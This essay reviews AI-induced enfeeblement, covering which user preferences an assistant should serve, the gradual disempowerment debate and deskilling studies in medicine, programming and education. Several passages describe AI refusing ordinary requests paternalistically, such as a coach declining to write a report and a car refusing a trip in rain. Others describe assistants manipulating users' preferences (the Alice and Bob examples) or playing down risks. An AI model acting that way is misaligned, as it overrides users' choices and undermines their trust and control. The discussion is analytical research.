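Suppose a woman gives up 3 units of convenience when she writes a report without help, but the practice brings her 4 units of benefit later. Practising leaves her 1 unit better off. But she weights the future at 0.7, so she values the later benefit at only 2.8 units (0.7 × 4) and delegates the report. She does the same every day and loses 1 unit each time. An assistant aligned with her requests complies, while one aligned with her considered preferences coaches her instead. Russell described this second kind of machine to 80,000 Hours, saying it would sometimes refuse to tie its owner's shoelaces.

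But the coach has to be right about her considered preferences, which can't be inferred from the figure of 0.7 alone. Perhaps she values everything later than today at 0.7 of its full worth. When she plans next week's work on a Sunday, the cost and the return are both in the future, so she values them at 2.1 and 2.8 and plans to practise. Each morning the cost is immediate and counts in full, so she changes her mind. In that case, the coach is supporting the plan she made herself.

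But perhaps she discounts things by a further factor of 0.7 for every week she has to wait. If the return comes a week after the practice, then on Sunday the cost looks like 2.1 and the return like 0.7 × 0.7 × 4 = 1.96, so she plans to delegate. A coach would then be overruling her settled preference for ease. To call practice her considered preference, the coach's designers would have to assume that reflection would make her more patient.

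AI that is aligned with people's requests can enfeeble anyone who is impatient enough. If it is instead aligned with their considered preferences, they should not lose skills that they would, on reflection, think worth the effort of keeping, though they may still lose others.

### Advice that narrows a person's options

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that AI aligned with what people intend would change what they intend. Psychologists have found that people can feel in control when they are not. Someone might therefore approve every recommendation without noticing that her options were disappearing.

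Mitelut and colleagues test the idea in simulations where a person repeatedly chooses among four options. In the simplest simulation, the options pay 1, 4, 10 and 100, with chances of 100, 25, 10 and 1 per cent respectively, so each is worth 1 on average. The person has no favourite, but an AI system that learns by watching 10,000 of her choices ranks the four options first 23, 28, 31 and 18 per cent of the time respectively, because some payoffs vary more than others.

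They then let the value the person places on each option drift at random, and she keeps using all four. Finally, they add a truthful AI adviser that knows her values exactly and slightly raises the value she places on whatever it recommends. This nudge is only 1/200 the size of the random influences, but over 10,000 steps she comes to rely on a single option.

Such a small nudge matters because it is steady, while random pushes mostly cancel out. After 10,000 random pushes of size 1, a value is typically about 100 units from where it began (the square root of 10,000). A steady push of 0.005 moves it 50 units in the same time. The adviser's push also reinforces itself, because the adviser is more likely to recommend an option that has already gained value.

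The result therefore depends on the assumption that the advice keeps pushing in one direction, as advice from a human friend with fixed tastes might. The simulated person also ends up with more reward than she would have had without the adviser, so she loses only variety. Mitelut and colleagues call this type of result catastrophic for humanity's future, which is a far stronger claim than a simulation with four interchangeable options can support. The simulation does show that an adviser can be honest, know someone's values perfectly and still narrow what she chooses.

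Their remedy is to score agency separately from reward. They add up the value of all the goals open to a person, and count a goal for less if an action would reduce its value. Suppose two careers are each worth 5 to someone, and an action would raise one to 9 and cut the other to 2. The plain total rises from 10 to 11, so the action looks good. If the career that lost value counts for a fifth of its new value, the total falls to 9 + 0.4 = 9.4, and the assistant advises against the action.

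Mitelut and colleagues expect critics to say that people's intentions already include a wish to keep control. They answer that AI systems learn intentions from human judgements, and people are poor judges of their own loss of control. That is a good reason to measure the loss separately. But Mitelut and colleagues also want AI systems to take over more and more of the measuring from people, so protecting a person's options would mean letting a machine decide which of them count.

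### An AI that acts in everyone's best interests

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, imagines AI that is far more intelligent than people and acts in humanity's best interests. People can follow its advice and have better careers, finances and relationships, or insist on deciding for themselves and do worse. As they hand over more decisions, they get worse at making them. Krook says this is not an alignment problem, because the AI does nothing wrong.

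Krook compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a court lets a guardian make someone's decisions for their own good. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021, and her father gained control of her money, her schedule and whether she could marry. Her case shows that such control can be intolerable to a capable adult. It illustrates enfeeblement less well, because Spears lost power but kept her skills, and went on touring and choreographing. The court also imposed the arrangement on her, whereas people choose to use an AI assistant.

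Krook's discussion of self-driving cars is closer to everyday delegation. In a study of insurance claims, Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers, which is a strong reason to let the car drive. Krook then imagines a car that refuses to take its owner to her best friend's birthday party because it is raining. But that car serves only her safety. A car that served her overall welfare would weigh the friendship against a small risk and probably drive her there carefully.

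The argument depends most on the premise that no reward can adequately compensate for lost autonomy. To defend it, Krook recalls the American slave owners who claimed their slaves were happy, and quotes Frederick Douglass's reply that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. Douglass refutes the owners by denying that the slaves were happy, so his reply does not show what a truly contented person would have lost. Taken literally, the premise would also mean that an airline passenger should not give up a little control in return for a safe flight.

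The premise that autonomy matters more than any reward also conflicts with the scenario, because an AI acting in people's best interests would then protect their autonomy. Krook's argument is more convincing if the AI doesn't take people's autonomy and they give it up themselves, one decision at a time. Each piece of advice is better than their own judgement, and the harm comes only from the cumulative effect of following it. To prevent that harm, the AI would have to withhold good advice from adults who asked for it.

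Whether an AI aligned with people's welfare would enfeeble them therefore depends on what welfare is. An AI could make people helpless and still serve their welfare if welfare is comfort or pleasure, but not if it consists largely in using one's own abilities, as John Tasioulas argues.

### A skill that other people need

Now suppose that the woman still gives up 3 units to practise, but the practice returns 2 to her and 3 to other people, perhaps because she could spot mistakes in a water system that her whole town uses. The total return is 5, so society gains 2 units whenever she practises, but she loses 1. She therefore delegates even if she gives the future its full weight, and society misses out on 2 units each time.

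An assistant aligned with her considered preferences will go along with this unless, on reflection, she counts her neighbours' gains at more than a third of her own. At exactly a third she would be indifferent, since 2 + 3 × ⅓ = 3.

| What the assistant is aligned with | When only she needs the skill | When other people need it too |
|---|---|---|
| Her requests | It complies, and she loses 1 | It complies, and society loses 2 |
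| Her considered preferences | It coaches her, if she would endorse that on reflection | It complies, unless she counts others' gains at more than a third of her own |
| Her welfare | It coaches her, if losing the skill makes her life worse | It complies, unless being useful to others is part of living well |
| Society as a whole | It coaches her | It coaches her, although she loses 1 |

Even assistants that serve individuals perfectly therefore do not solve the collective problem. If everyone in the town were in her position, each would be 2 units better off if all of them practised than if none did. But each could gain 1 more unit by delegating while the others kept practising. They could all sincerely vote for a rule requiring practice and still delegate if practice were optional.

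Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, build the same gap into a model of a whole community. Good decisions in the model require general knowledge, such as how bonds work, and knowledge of one's own situation, such as how much risk one can afford. People who study learn about both at once and add a little general knowledge to a stock that everyone shares. The AI system gives each person accurate advice about her own situation, so she makes better decisions today but studies less, and the shared stock shrinks.

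In the model, general knowledge eventually falls to zero if people cut their effort sharply and the AI's advice is accurate enough. This happens even though nobody is misled and the AI serves each user well. Beyond a certain point, more accurate advice leaves people worse off in the long run. The MIT Stone Center's summary describes the resulting policy as a temporary moratorium on AI agents while public knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. Governments would be making every assistant less useful to its user for the sake of the community.

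That remedy would be drastic, and the collapse it is meant to prevent may not happen. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that shared knowledge survives if professional norms, curiosity or institutional duties keep people studying. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model consists of identical cohorts whose lives do not overlap, and argues that adding overlapping generations with different preferences would change its results about stability. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that programmers now ask and answer fewer questions on Stack Overflow because they ask AI instead. This evidence supports the first step of the argument, that people contribute less, but not the claim that shared knowledge then collapses.

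Acemoglu and colleagues also consider AI that produces general knowledge by itself, so that some knowledge survives even if people stop contributing. That would protect the quality of decisions but not human ability, because the model measures the knowledge available to people, not what they could do unaided.

Meng's *Cognitive Debt* (2026) identifies three ways AI users harm others. People who rely on the same systems fail together when those systems fail. Fewer people can check AI's output. And each person who works faster with AI raises the standard everyone else has to meet.

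Meng's users also misjudge their risk, because they estimate the chance of a failure from recent experience. Suppose a user starts at 10 per cent and lowers her estimate by a tenth after every period without a failure. After ten such periods she believes the risk is about 3.5 per cent, while the true risk has been rising as everyone becomes more dependent. A truthful assistant could correct that mistake but could not make her bear the costs that fall on other people, so Meng proposes a tax on AI use that rises with society's dependence.

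AI aligned with society as a whole could not, by definition, enfeeble people in a way that left society worse off overall. But this is true only because the definition assumes it. Designers would still have to decide what counts as a loss to society, and people disagree about how much a society should give up to keep its members competent. Gabriel thinks the central task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse.

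### Which self should the machine serve?

So far the woman's values have stayed the same. While she cares about her skill, a day of practice is worth 4 units to her and an easy day is worth 3. Suppose a year of delegating makes her stop caring about the skill and raises the value of an easy day to 5. If her assistant adds up her satisfaction as she feels it each day, delegating loses 1 unit a day in the first year, then gains 1 a day for the rest of her life. By the third year, the total is higher than if she had kept practicing. Judged by her original values, delegating loses 1 unit every day for the rest of her life.

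*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024), which Russell co-wrote, studies this problem in general. In one example, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to eat well, and she ends up content with her fast food. She then approves of what the assistant did, though her earlier self might be horrified.

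They also give a numerical example in which an AI system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob hates the first conspiracy video, which scores −100, but it changes him, and he rates each later one at +100. After three videos the total is +100. A system that maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it will therefore convert him, even if it always predicts correctly what he will enjoy.

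An assistant could instead serve the preferences its user had at the start. This protects Bob if he starts out sceptical, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist, the assistant will keep him one. The same rule would protect the skills of adults who valued them before they had an assistant. A child who grew up depending on AI would have no earlier, more independent preferences for the assistant to serve, so it would help keep her dependent.

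Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining alignment when preferences can change. Each either permits influence that people might object to or is so cautious that, in many situations, the AI should do nothing. Caution is particularly hard to apply to enfeeblement because the user changes whether or not the assistant helps. If it writes her report, her skill fades, and if it refuses, she has to practise.

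Sometimes a person would be dissatisfied whatever their AI assistant did. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life if he had it. If an assistant motivated him to pursue poetry, he would be displeased once he became a poet, but if it left him alone, he would be disappointed now. Some people may likewise admire self-reliance but dislike practising it.

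*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) offers a partial answer. It argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence of what matters to someone and should not itself be the target of alignment. One user may delegate her letters because she is nursing a sick parent, and another because she has stopped believing that she can write. An assistant that understood their reasons could write the first user's letters and encourage the second to try writing her own. This works as long as the second user's deeper values outlast the change in her preferences. If reliance has altered those values too, the assistant again has to choose between her earlier and present selves.

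*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* warns, much as Russell did, that people may adapt their preferences to their circumstances. But a dependent person's contentment is still some evidence that she has lost nothing, because people are sometimes glad to give things up. It might help to ask her whether she would take back a skill she has lost if doing so required no effort. If she says yes, she misses the skill and is only avoiding the work. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people usually find acceptable ways to help friends who are changing, without a theory of which version of the friend to serve.

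### Would aligned AI warn people in time?

An AI system that could run a power grid could presumably also predict that its users were losing the ability to run one. An aligned system would warn them, and they could ask it what to do. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made this argument about people losing influence in the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*. He expects people to ask AI systems where a form of government would lead, and to choose another if the answer is human disempowerment. Tom Davidson adds in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that refusing to hand control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent.

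Aligned AI could also help people reach agreements. In the water example, the neighbours could pay the woman 2 units whenever she practised. She would then be 1 unit better off (2 + 2 − 3), and so would they (3 − 2). People seldom make such bargains because finding everyone affected and agreeing on a price takes effort, but AI systems could do both easily.

This strong reply shows that a capable and truthful AI would remove ignorance as a cause of enfeeblement. But it is incomplete, because Greenblatt expects people to keep their influence through AI representatives, and relying on representatives would not preserve people's skills.

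It is also uncertain whether AI would make agreement easier. In comments on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors says that even fully aligned personal AI representatives might not solve important collective problems. The co-author thinks this depends mainly on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. If neighbouring states in an arms race each had an AI diplomat, the diplomats might end the race, or they might compete to make binding threats first. Less sophisticated diplomats might also reject a complicated deal for fear of a trap.

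Preserving skills looks easier than stopping an AI race because it doesn't require everyone to cooperate. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter pointed out that the race goes on if only half the decision-makers let their assistants negotiate a treaty against reckless AI development. But if half of a country's towns agreed to keep training water engineers, the country would probably have enough engineers to teach the rest. Firms that compete on cost would still be tempted to leave the training to others.

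#### Warnings that people do not want

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, raised a deeper doubt in the same discussion, which he called a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom": if people lack wisdom, an AI system that satisfies their preferences will not create it. People may prefer not to think hard about a subject or question a cherished belief, and an assistant that respects those preferences is still doing what they want, even if they end up miserable. When a choice has a good consequence and a bad one, the assistant can also change what people prefer by drawing their attention to one or the other.

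Designers could tell the assistant to give more weight to the preferences that people would endorse on reflection. But Byrnes notes that the designers would then be imposing their own view of which preferences matter. The assistant would also be trying to change its users, which fits badly with the idea that they control it. If the designers have made a mistake, users may not be able to correct it. Byrnes also gives optimistic answers, including that it is an exaggeration to say people would no longer be in control, and does not decide between the two sides.

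Paternalism comes in degrees, so this doubt does not rule out warnings. An assistant that tells the woman once a month that her writing is getting worse leaves the choice to her, while one that refuses to write her report takes it away. The warning respects her more than the refusal but also protects her less, because she already knows exactly what practice would bring her and delegates anyway.

#### The choice of a more compliant assistant

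People can also choose an assistant that doesn't warn them. When the woman's practice benefits only her, she gives up 3 to practice and looks likely to get back 2.8. A coach could make up for that gap of 0.2 and keep her as a customer by making practice slightly more enjoyable or charging slightly less. When most of the benefit goes to others, she still gives up 3, but her return looks like only 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. The gap is now 1.6, eight times as large, so competition between assistants will protect private skills better than public ones.

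In Davidson's story of gradual disempowerment, most people use AI that plays down the long-term risks, while a few companies sell truthful AI to those who want it. Everyone else denies that this AI is more truthful and takes its warnings as an attack on their own status. They ignore rigorous studies showing that the AI they use gives them a worse picture of the world. Anyone in this story can buy aligned AI, but it prevents little because the people who need its warnings are the least likely to choose it.

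Kulveit suspects that the assistant itself might also have to withhold some advice. In reply to Greenblatt, he imagined an AI that admits people are losing power and that the remedy is a massive reform of government. The AI says it cannot advise on destabilising the government because that would be illegal, and offers them mental health advice instead. Such limits would seldom stop an AI from warning people about lost skills, since it is legal to tell them to practise.

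#### Disagreement about whether anything is lost

The reply assumes that an AI system would recognise enfeeblement as a harm. In a forum discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett argued that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. He pointed out that the Industrial Revolution reduced the aristocracy's influence and that people do not generally regret it. One could say the same of many lost skills. But when aristocrats lost their influence, other people gained it. If everyone forgot how to run a water system, the ability would pass to machines, and the disagreement is about whether that matters.

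A truthful assistant can tell people that fewer of them can repair a pump or write, and what will probably happen as a result. But its predictions can't show whether they should mind. It treats the change as a loss if it warns them and as harmless if it says nothing.

Keeping every skill in case people later decide that it matters is not always worth the effort, even though a skill is easier to drop than to recover. If practising a skill takes effort worth 3 units and returns 4 only if the skill turns out to matter, practice is worthwhile only when the chance of that is above 75 per cent. Few people could be so sure about most of their skills. A society can use less effort by doing what Appiah described and keeping a reserve skill alive in a few people.

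## What studies of AI use show about skill, judgement and motivation

Warnings about enfeeblement depend on a chain of effects in which people who hand work to AI practise less and so can do less without it, then become worse at overseeing it, and eventually can no longer govern themselves. Researchers have begun to test the first links on doctors, programmers, students and office workers, with mixed results.

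### Doctors working without their AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for growths that could turn into cancer, and AI software can point out suspicious spots on the screen. Appiah weighs AI's benefits against a fall in unaided detection, from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent of examinations, reported in a 2025 study of four Polish centres by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, they compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without AI, 795 in the three months before the software arrived and 648 in the three months after. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the AI was not assigned at random, so the later patients may have differed from the earlier ones, or detection may vary with the season. The review found no other direct evidence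 of such deskilling among clinicians.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for the same effect in Norway and did not find it. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before the AI software was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. They measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Among the seven less experienced doctors, this rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI. After its removal, the figure was 36.3 per cent, which was not significantly different from the start after adjusting for differences between patients. For the six experienced doctors, the figures in the three phases were 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent.

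The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The confidence interval for Norway's experienced doctors runs from about 23 per cent to about 31 per cent. The low end would be a fall nearly as large as Poland's, and the high end would be a rise. These doctors also gained nothing measurable from the software while they had it, and people who never relied on a tool lose little when it is removed. In Poland, doctors still routinely used AI for other patients. A doctor who expects to have the software again the next day may search less carefully without it, and that habit would be easier to reverse than a lost skill. One weakness of the Norwegian figures is that three of the less experienced doctors carried out 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

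Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who first trained in endoscopy with AI later performed better on quality measures than doctors who had trained conventionally. But they looked back at the records of only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could have produced the difference.

### Learning with an assistant at hand

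In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran an experiment for Anthropic on whether programmers learn less when AI helps them. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The review *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) gives average scores of about 50 per cent for those who had the assistant and 67 per cent for the others. The gap is 0.74 standard deviations, so the average programmer without AI outscored roughly three-quarters of those with it. Programmers with the assistant did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

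The gap was widest on questions about debugging. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, and Anthropic's own engineers worried about losing that practice.

Results varied greatly with how people used the assistant. Four people who let it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39 per cent. Another four, who kept asking it to find and fix their errors, took 31 minutes and scored 24 per cent. Seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent, close to the average without AI. These groups are very small, and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions.

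The experiment measured what people learned about one library in about an hour, so it cannot show that the gap lasts or that experienced programmers forget what they already know. It may also understate the effect of newer tools. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with AI agents, because writing questions for a chat assistant makes people think about the task, and people need to ask an agent fewer questions.

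A short period of AI help can also lower unaided performance on familiar tasks. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports three experiments in which some participants practised with GPT-5 in a sidebar, then lost it without warning before a three-question test.

| Experiment | Correct answers after AI help | Correct answers without earlier help | Questions skipped (after AI help / without) |
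|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved version | 71% | 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first version exaggerated the gap. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak participants with AI could copy the answers and stay in the study. In the second version, everyone took a test before the AI became available, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. In that version, the difference in skipping was too small to rule out chance, though it reappeared in the reading experiment.

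A quarter of an hour is too short a time to forget fractions. The participants without AI had solved about a dozen more problems by themselves, and those with AI had just lost a convenient helper, so the results are better evidence of missed practice and lower motivation than of skill decay. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so participants could skip problems without losing money, whereas a nurse or an engineer who gave up as easily would face consequences. However, the school mathematics trial by Bastani and colleagues also found lower unaided scores after practice with AI, so the pattern is not limited to paid volunteers doing online tasks.

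### The essay-writing study and its critics

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, attracted wide attention and introduced the phrase "cognitive debt". Fifty-four people wrote essays in three sessions while researchers recorded their brain activity with EEG. Eighteen used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 had no tool. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connections between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had the most trouble quoting from them. In a fourth session, 18 participants switched conditions, and those who gave up ChatGPT did not fully reach the level of those who had worked without a tool.

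Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that the original study needed about 159 participants. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* describes up to 1,000 statistical tests but does not make clear how it corrected for running so many. Without correction, 1,000 tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would yield about 50 "significant" results even if ChatGPT had no effect. The paper also reports one result from the fourth session in opposite directions in two places.

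Even if the EEG results were flawless, weaker connectivity might reflect lower motivation or a different strategy. Someone copying text from ChatGPT also has less reason to remember it. Stanković and colleagues point out that search engine users were as good at quoting their essays as participants who had no tool, which counts against the idea that any outside help creates cognitive debt. The study is evidence that people engage less with an essay that ChatGPT largely wrote for them, but it is poor evidence that they become worse writers.

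### Judgement at work and in private life

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 319 knowledge workers to describe a total of 936 tasks for which they had used AI. Workers who trusted the AI more reported less critical thinking on those tasks, while those who trusted their own ability more reported more. Many said their effort had moved from producing material to checking it and fitting it together.

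The survey had no group working without AI and no test of ability, and people are poor observers of their own thinking. Its central result could also have a harmless explanation, since it can be sensible to check reliable software less. Michael Gerlich's separate survey of 666 people found lower critical-thinking scores among frequent AI users. But as *When AI performs, what remains?* notes, a survey taken at one moment cannot show the cause, and people who dislike hard thinking may be quicker to adopt AI.

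Private decisions are harder to study because they seldom have a correct answer. For *Who's in Charge?*, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgements, or take over actions that ought to express their values. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three, at 0.076 per cent of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily.

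Moderate or severe cases made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1 per cent of those about software. Some users asked for every message to a romantic partner, sent it almost unchanged and came back for the next. A few later expressed regret, saying things such as "it wasn't me". In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the flagged ones received more approval than average. This fits Russell's worry that people will choose more help than is good for them, although users may have had good reasons to be pleased.

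These figures mostly measure the potential for harm. Researchers saw signs that users had acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations, which they regard as a lower limit because people rarely return to report a regret. The classifier adds uncertainty because its rating counted as agreeing with a human's if the two were within one level on a four-level scale. They agreed more than 95 per cent of the time by this measure, but it would count a mild case rated as moderate as agreement.

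The study also does not measure enfeeblement. It defines disempowerment by what happens to a person in a given situation, whether or not her abilities change, and it counts deskilling only when she needs the lost skill to see the world accurately or act on her values. One conversation cannot show whether a user who asks for a script for writing to her partner is unable to write it herself or is only tired.

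### Longer periods and pooled results

*When AI performs, what remains?* concludes that most of the evidence covers individuals over minutes to weeks, and that researchers have largely inferred the effects on organisations. One exception, summarised in *PAUSE* (2026), is an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on problems that AI could solve for them, and they did worse on later supervised questions. This is the best sign so far that less practice leads to lasting losses outside the laboratory. But nobody assigned ChatGPT to some students and withheld it from others, so changes in schools or students over the same years may explain part of the result.

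*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two meta-analyses, which pooled 79 and 54 classroom studies and found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. It leaves open whether generative AI will break this pattern. Unlike a calculator, a chatbot can do the whole exercise, and *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) argues that the important question is whether AI displaces the mental work through which people learn. If that is right, an average over all uses of AI would be of little use, because it would mix students who ask for explanations with students who ask for answers.

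### Young mathematicians and the will to continue

People may keep a skill but lose the wish to develop it. In *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from almost 60 institutions. About 70 per cent said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, reports from the same survey that 9 per cent said they had become more likely to stay, and that 77 per cent felt less motivated to do research while 10 per cent felt more motivated.

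This is strong evidence of discouragement among the people who answered, but it is less certain how typical they are. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研：AI让七成研究生萌生退意* (2026), the questionnaire began as an opinion survey within one MIT department and then spread to other universities. Mathematicians upset about AI may have been more likely to share it and fill it in. The respondents also answered before Anthropic's Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, so the mood may have changed since.

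The survey provides less evidence about willingness to learn. Its main question was how likely people were to stay in academic mathematics, and 76 per cent thought that a permanent post would become harder to get. A student who leaves for that reason might go on studying mathematics for pleasure or use it in another job. Motivation to do research is more closely related to willingness to learn, but someone who has lost hope of discovering a theorem first might still want to understand it and work through a proof that AI has found.

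Enfeeblement comes from relying on AI, but reliance does not seem to be what discouraged most of these mathematicians. More than half disliked using AI for research, though DeepTech reports that over 60 per cent paid for subscriptions themselves, mainly out of fear of falling behind, and about 17 per cent paid $200 a month. Their discouragement looks more like the anticipatory disinvestment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace. It could still leave the next generation with fewer mathematicians.

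There is little evidence that AI use itself reduces the will to learn. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) cites a finding that undergraduates who often used chatbots for their subject reported less autonomy in learning than those who seldom did. But students who already had little drive may be the ones who turn to chatbots most. A better test would follow the same students for several years and record whether they chose to learn difficult things that AI could already do.

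### From practice to self-government

| Link in the chain | Most relevant findings | What nobody has yet shown |
|---|---|---|
| AI use reduces practice | Students in the data that *PAUSE* describes spent less time on problems AI could solve; Shen and Tamkin's AI users met fewer errors | How much practice people replace with other, harder work |
| Less practice lowers unaided ability | Lower scores in Shen and Tamkin's quiz and in the fraction and reading tests; conflicting results in colonoscopy | That experts lose established skills for good |
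| Lower ability weakens oversight | Shen and Tamkin's gap in debugging; self-reports from Lee and colleagues | That people who have lost skill miss more of an AI system's errors at work |
| Weaker oversight ends self-government | No direct evidence | That any institution has lost control in this way |

The strongest evidence is for the second link, among beginners, and the evidence for the third link is indirect. Oversight requires debugging skill, but Shen and Tamkin did not ask anyone to supervise an AI system. To test the third link, researchers could plant errors in an AI system's work and see whether its regular users catch fewer of them than similar people who have kept practising without it.

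The third link can also fail, because people don't always need to be able to do the work in order to oversee it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to about 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. DeepTech notes that the computer check succeeded before mathematicians had understood the argument. But no similar program can certify that a hospital has chosen the right treatment policy.

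Findings about individuals are hard to extend to institutions because people work in groups. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes work by Margaret-Anne Storey, who uses "cognitive debt" to mean a team's loss of shared understanding of its own system. This loss resembles the one in Forster's story, and adding up individual test scores would not reveal it. The total also would not show whether a team could manage because one member had kept a skill that the others had lost.

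### What measuring a whole population would take

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why existing data cannot settle how AI affects learning. Records of AI use cover huge numbers of people but mostly show them using skills they already have. Controlled experiments can show whether people acquire new skills, but only on a small scale. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning across society.

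A national average could hide the problem for years. Suppose 5 per cent of a profession retires each year and the replacements, who trained with AI, score 20 per cent lower on a test taken without it. The profession's average falls by only 1 per cent a year, because most members learned their skills earlier. Investigators would do better to compare people at the same career stage, such as newly qualified nurses in 2027 and in 2032. This would make the broad monitoring that Critch and Krueger proposed in *ARCHES* more sensitive to the effects of AI.

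Small effects also require large samples to detect. An experiment with about 30 people in each group has a good chance of detecting a gap as large as Shen and Tamkin's, but it would need about 6,300 in each group to detect a decline of 0.05 standard deviations. A decline of that size would hardly matter in one year, but if it recurred every year for ten years, it would add up to half a standard deviation.

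The tests would have to be supervised. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, about 35 and 25 per cent of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Finding a comparison group is harder still, because people who avoid AI by choice may differ from users in age, income or attitude. If a health service introduced a system in some hospitals a year or two before others, in random order, the later hospitals could serve as the comparison until they received it.

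Researchers would then need to retest people after a period of renewed practice. Two groups of doctors might show the same drop in unaided detection, but one might recover within a week while the other needed two years of retraining. Only the second result would begin to support the claim that lost skills are hard to recover.

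## Designing AI systems that keep their users capable

In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers who chose to ask the assistant only about concepts scored almost as well on the quiz as those who had no assistant. Designers have tried to get everyone to use assistants this way by changing how the assistants respond, what their training rewards and what rules they follow. These proposals are more specific than the research on moral decision-making that Hendrycks and Mazeika called for in 2022, and researchers have tried some of them on real users.

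### An ordinary chatbot and a tutor

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared two chatbots built on OpenAI's GPT-4 at a large high school in Turkey. Nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes took part in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, students worked through practice problems, and then they took an exam without laptops, books or notes. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

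The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three conditions, which differed only during practice. One group had just their textbooks and notes. The other two also had an AI tool, either GPT Base, which worked much like ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which gave hints. The table shows average marks out of 1, adjusted for students' earlier grades and other differences.

| | Practice | Exam without AI |
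|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes only | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| GPT Base | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| GPT Tutor | 0.65 | 0.32 |

GPT Base raised practice marks by 48 per cent and lowered exam marks by 17 per cent. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice marks and left exam marks about the same as without AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports exam effects of −0.19 standard deviations for GPT Base and −0.01 for GPT Tutor. The GPT Base effect would place the average user at roughly the 42nd percentile of students who had no AI. The GPT Tutor estimate is imprecise, because the data are compatible with anything from a 9 per cent loss to a 7 per cent gain.

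*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, includes the instructions for both chatbots. GPT Tutor had to ask for the student's own work before helping, reveal as little as possible at first, and never give the full solution. A student who typed in only the right answer had to explain it. Teachers also gave GPT Tutor the correct solutions and lists of common mistakes.

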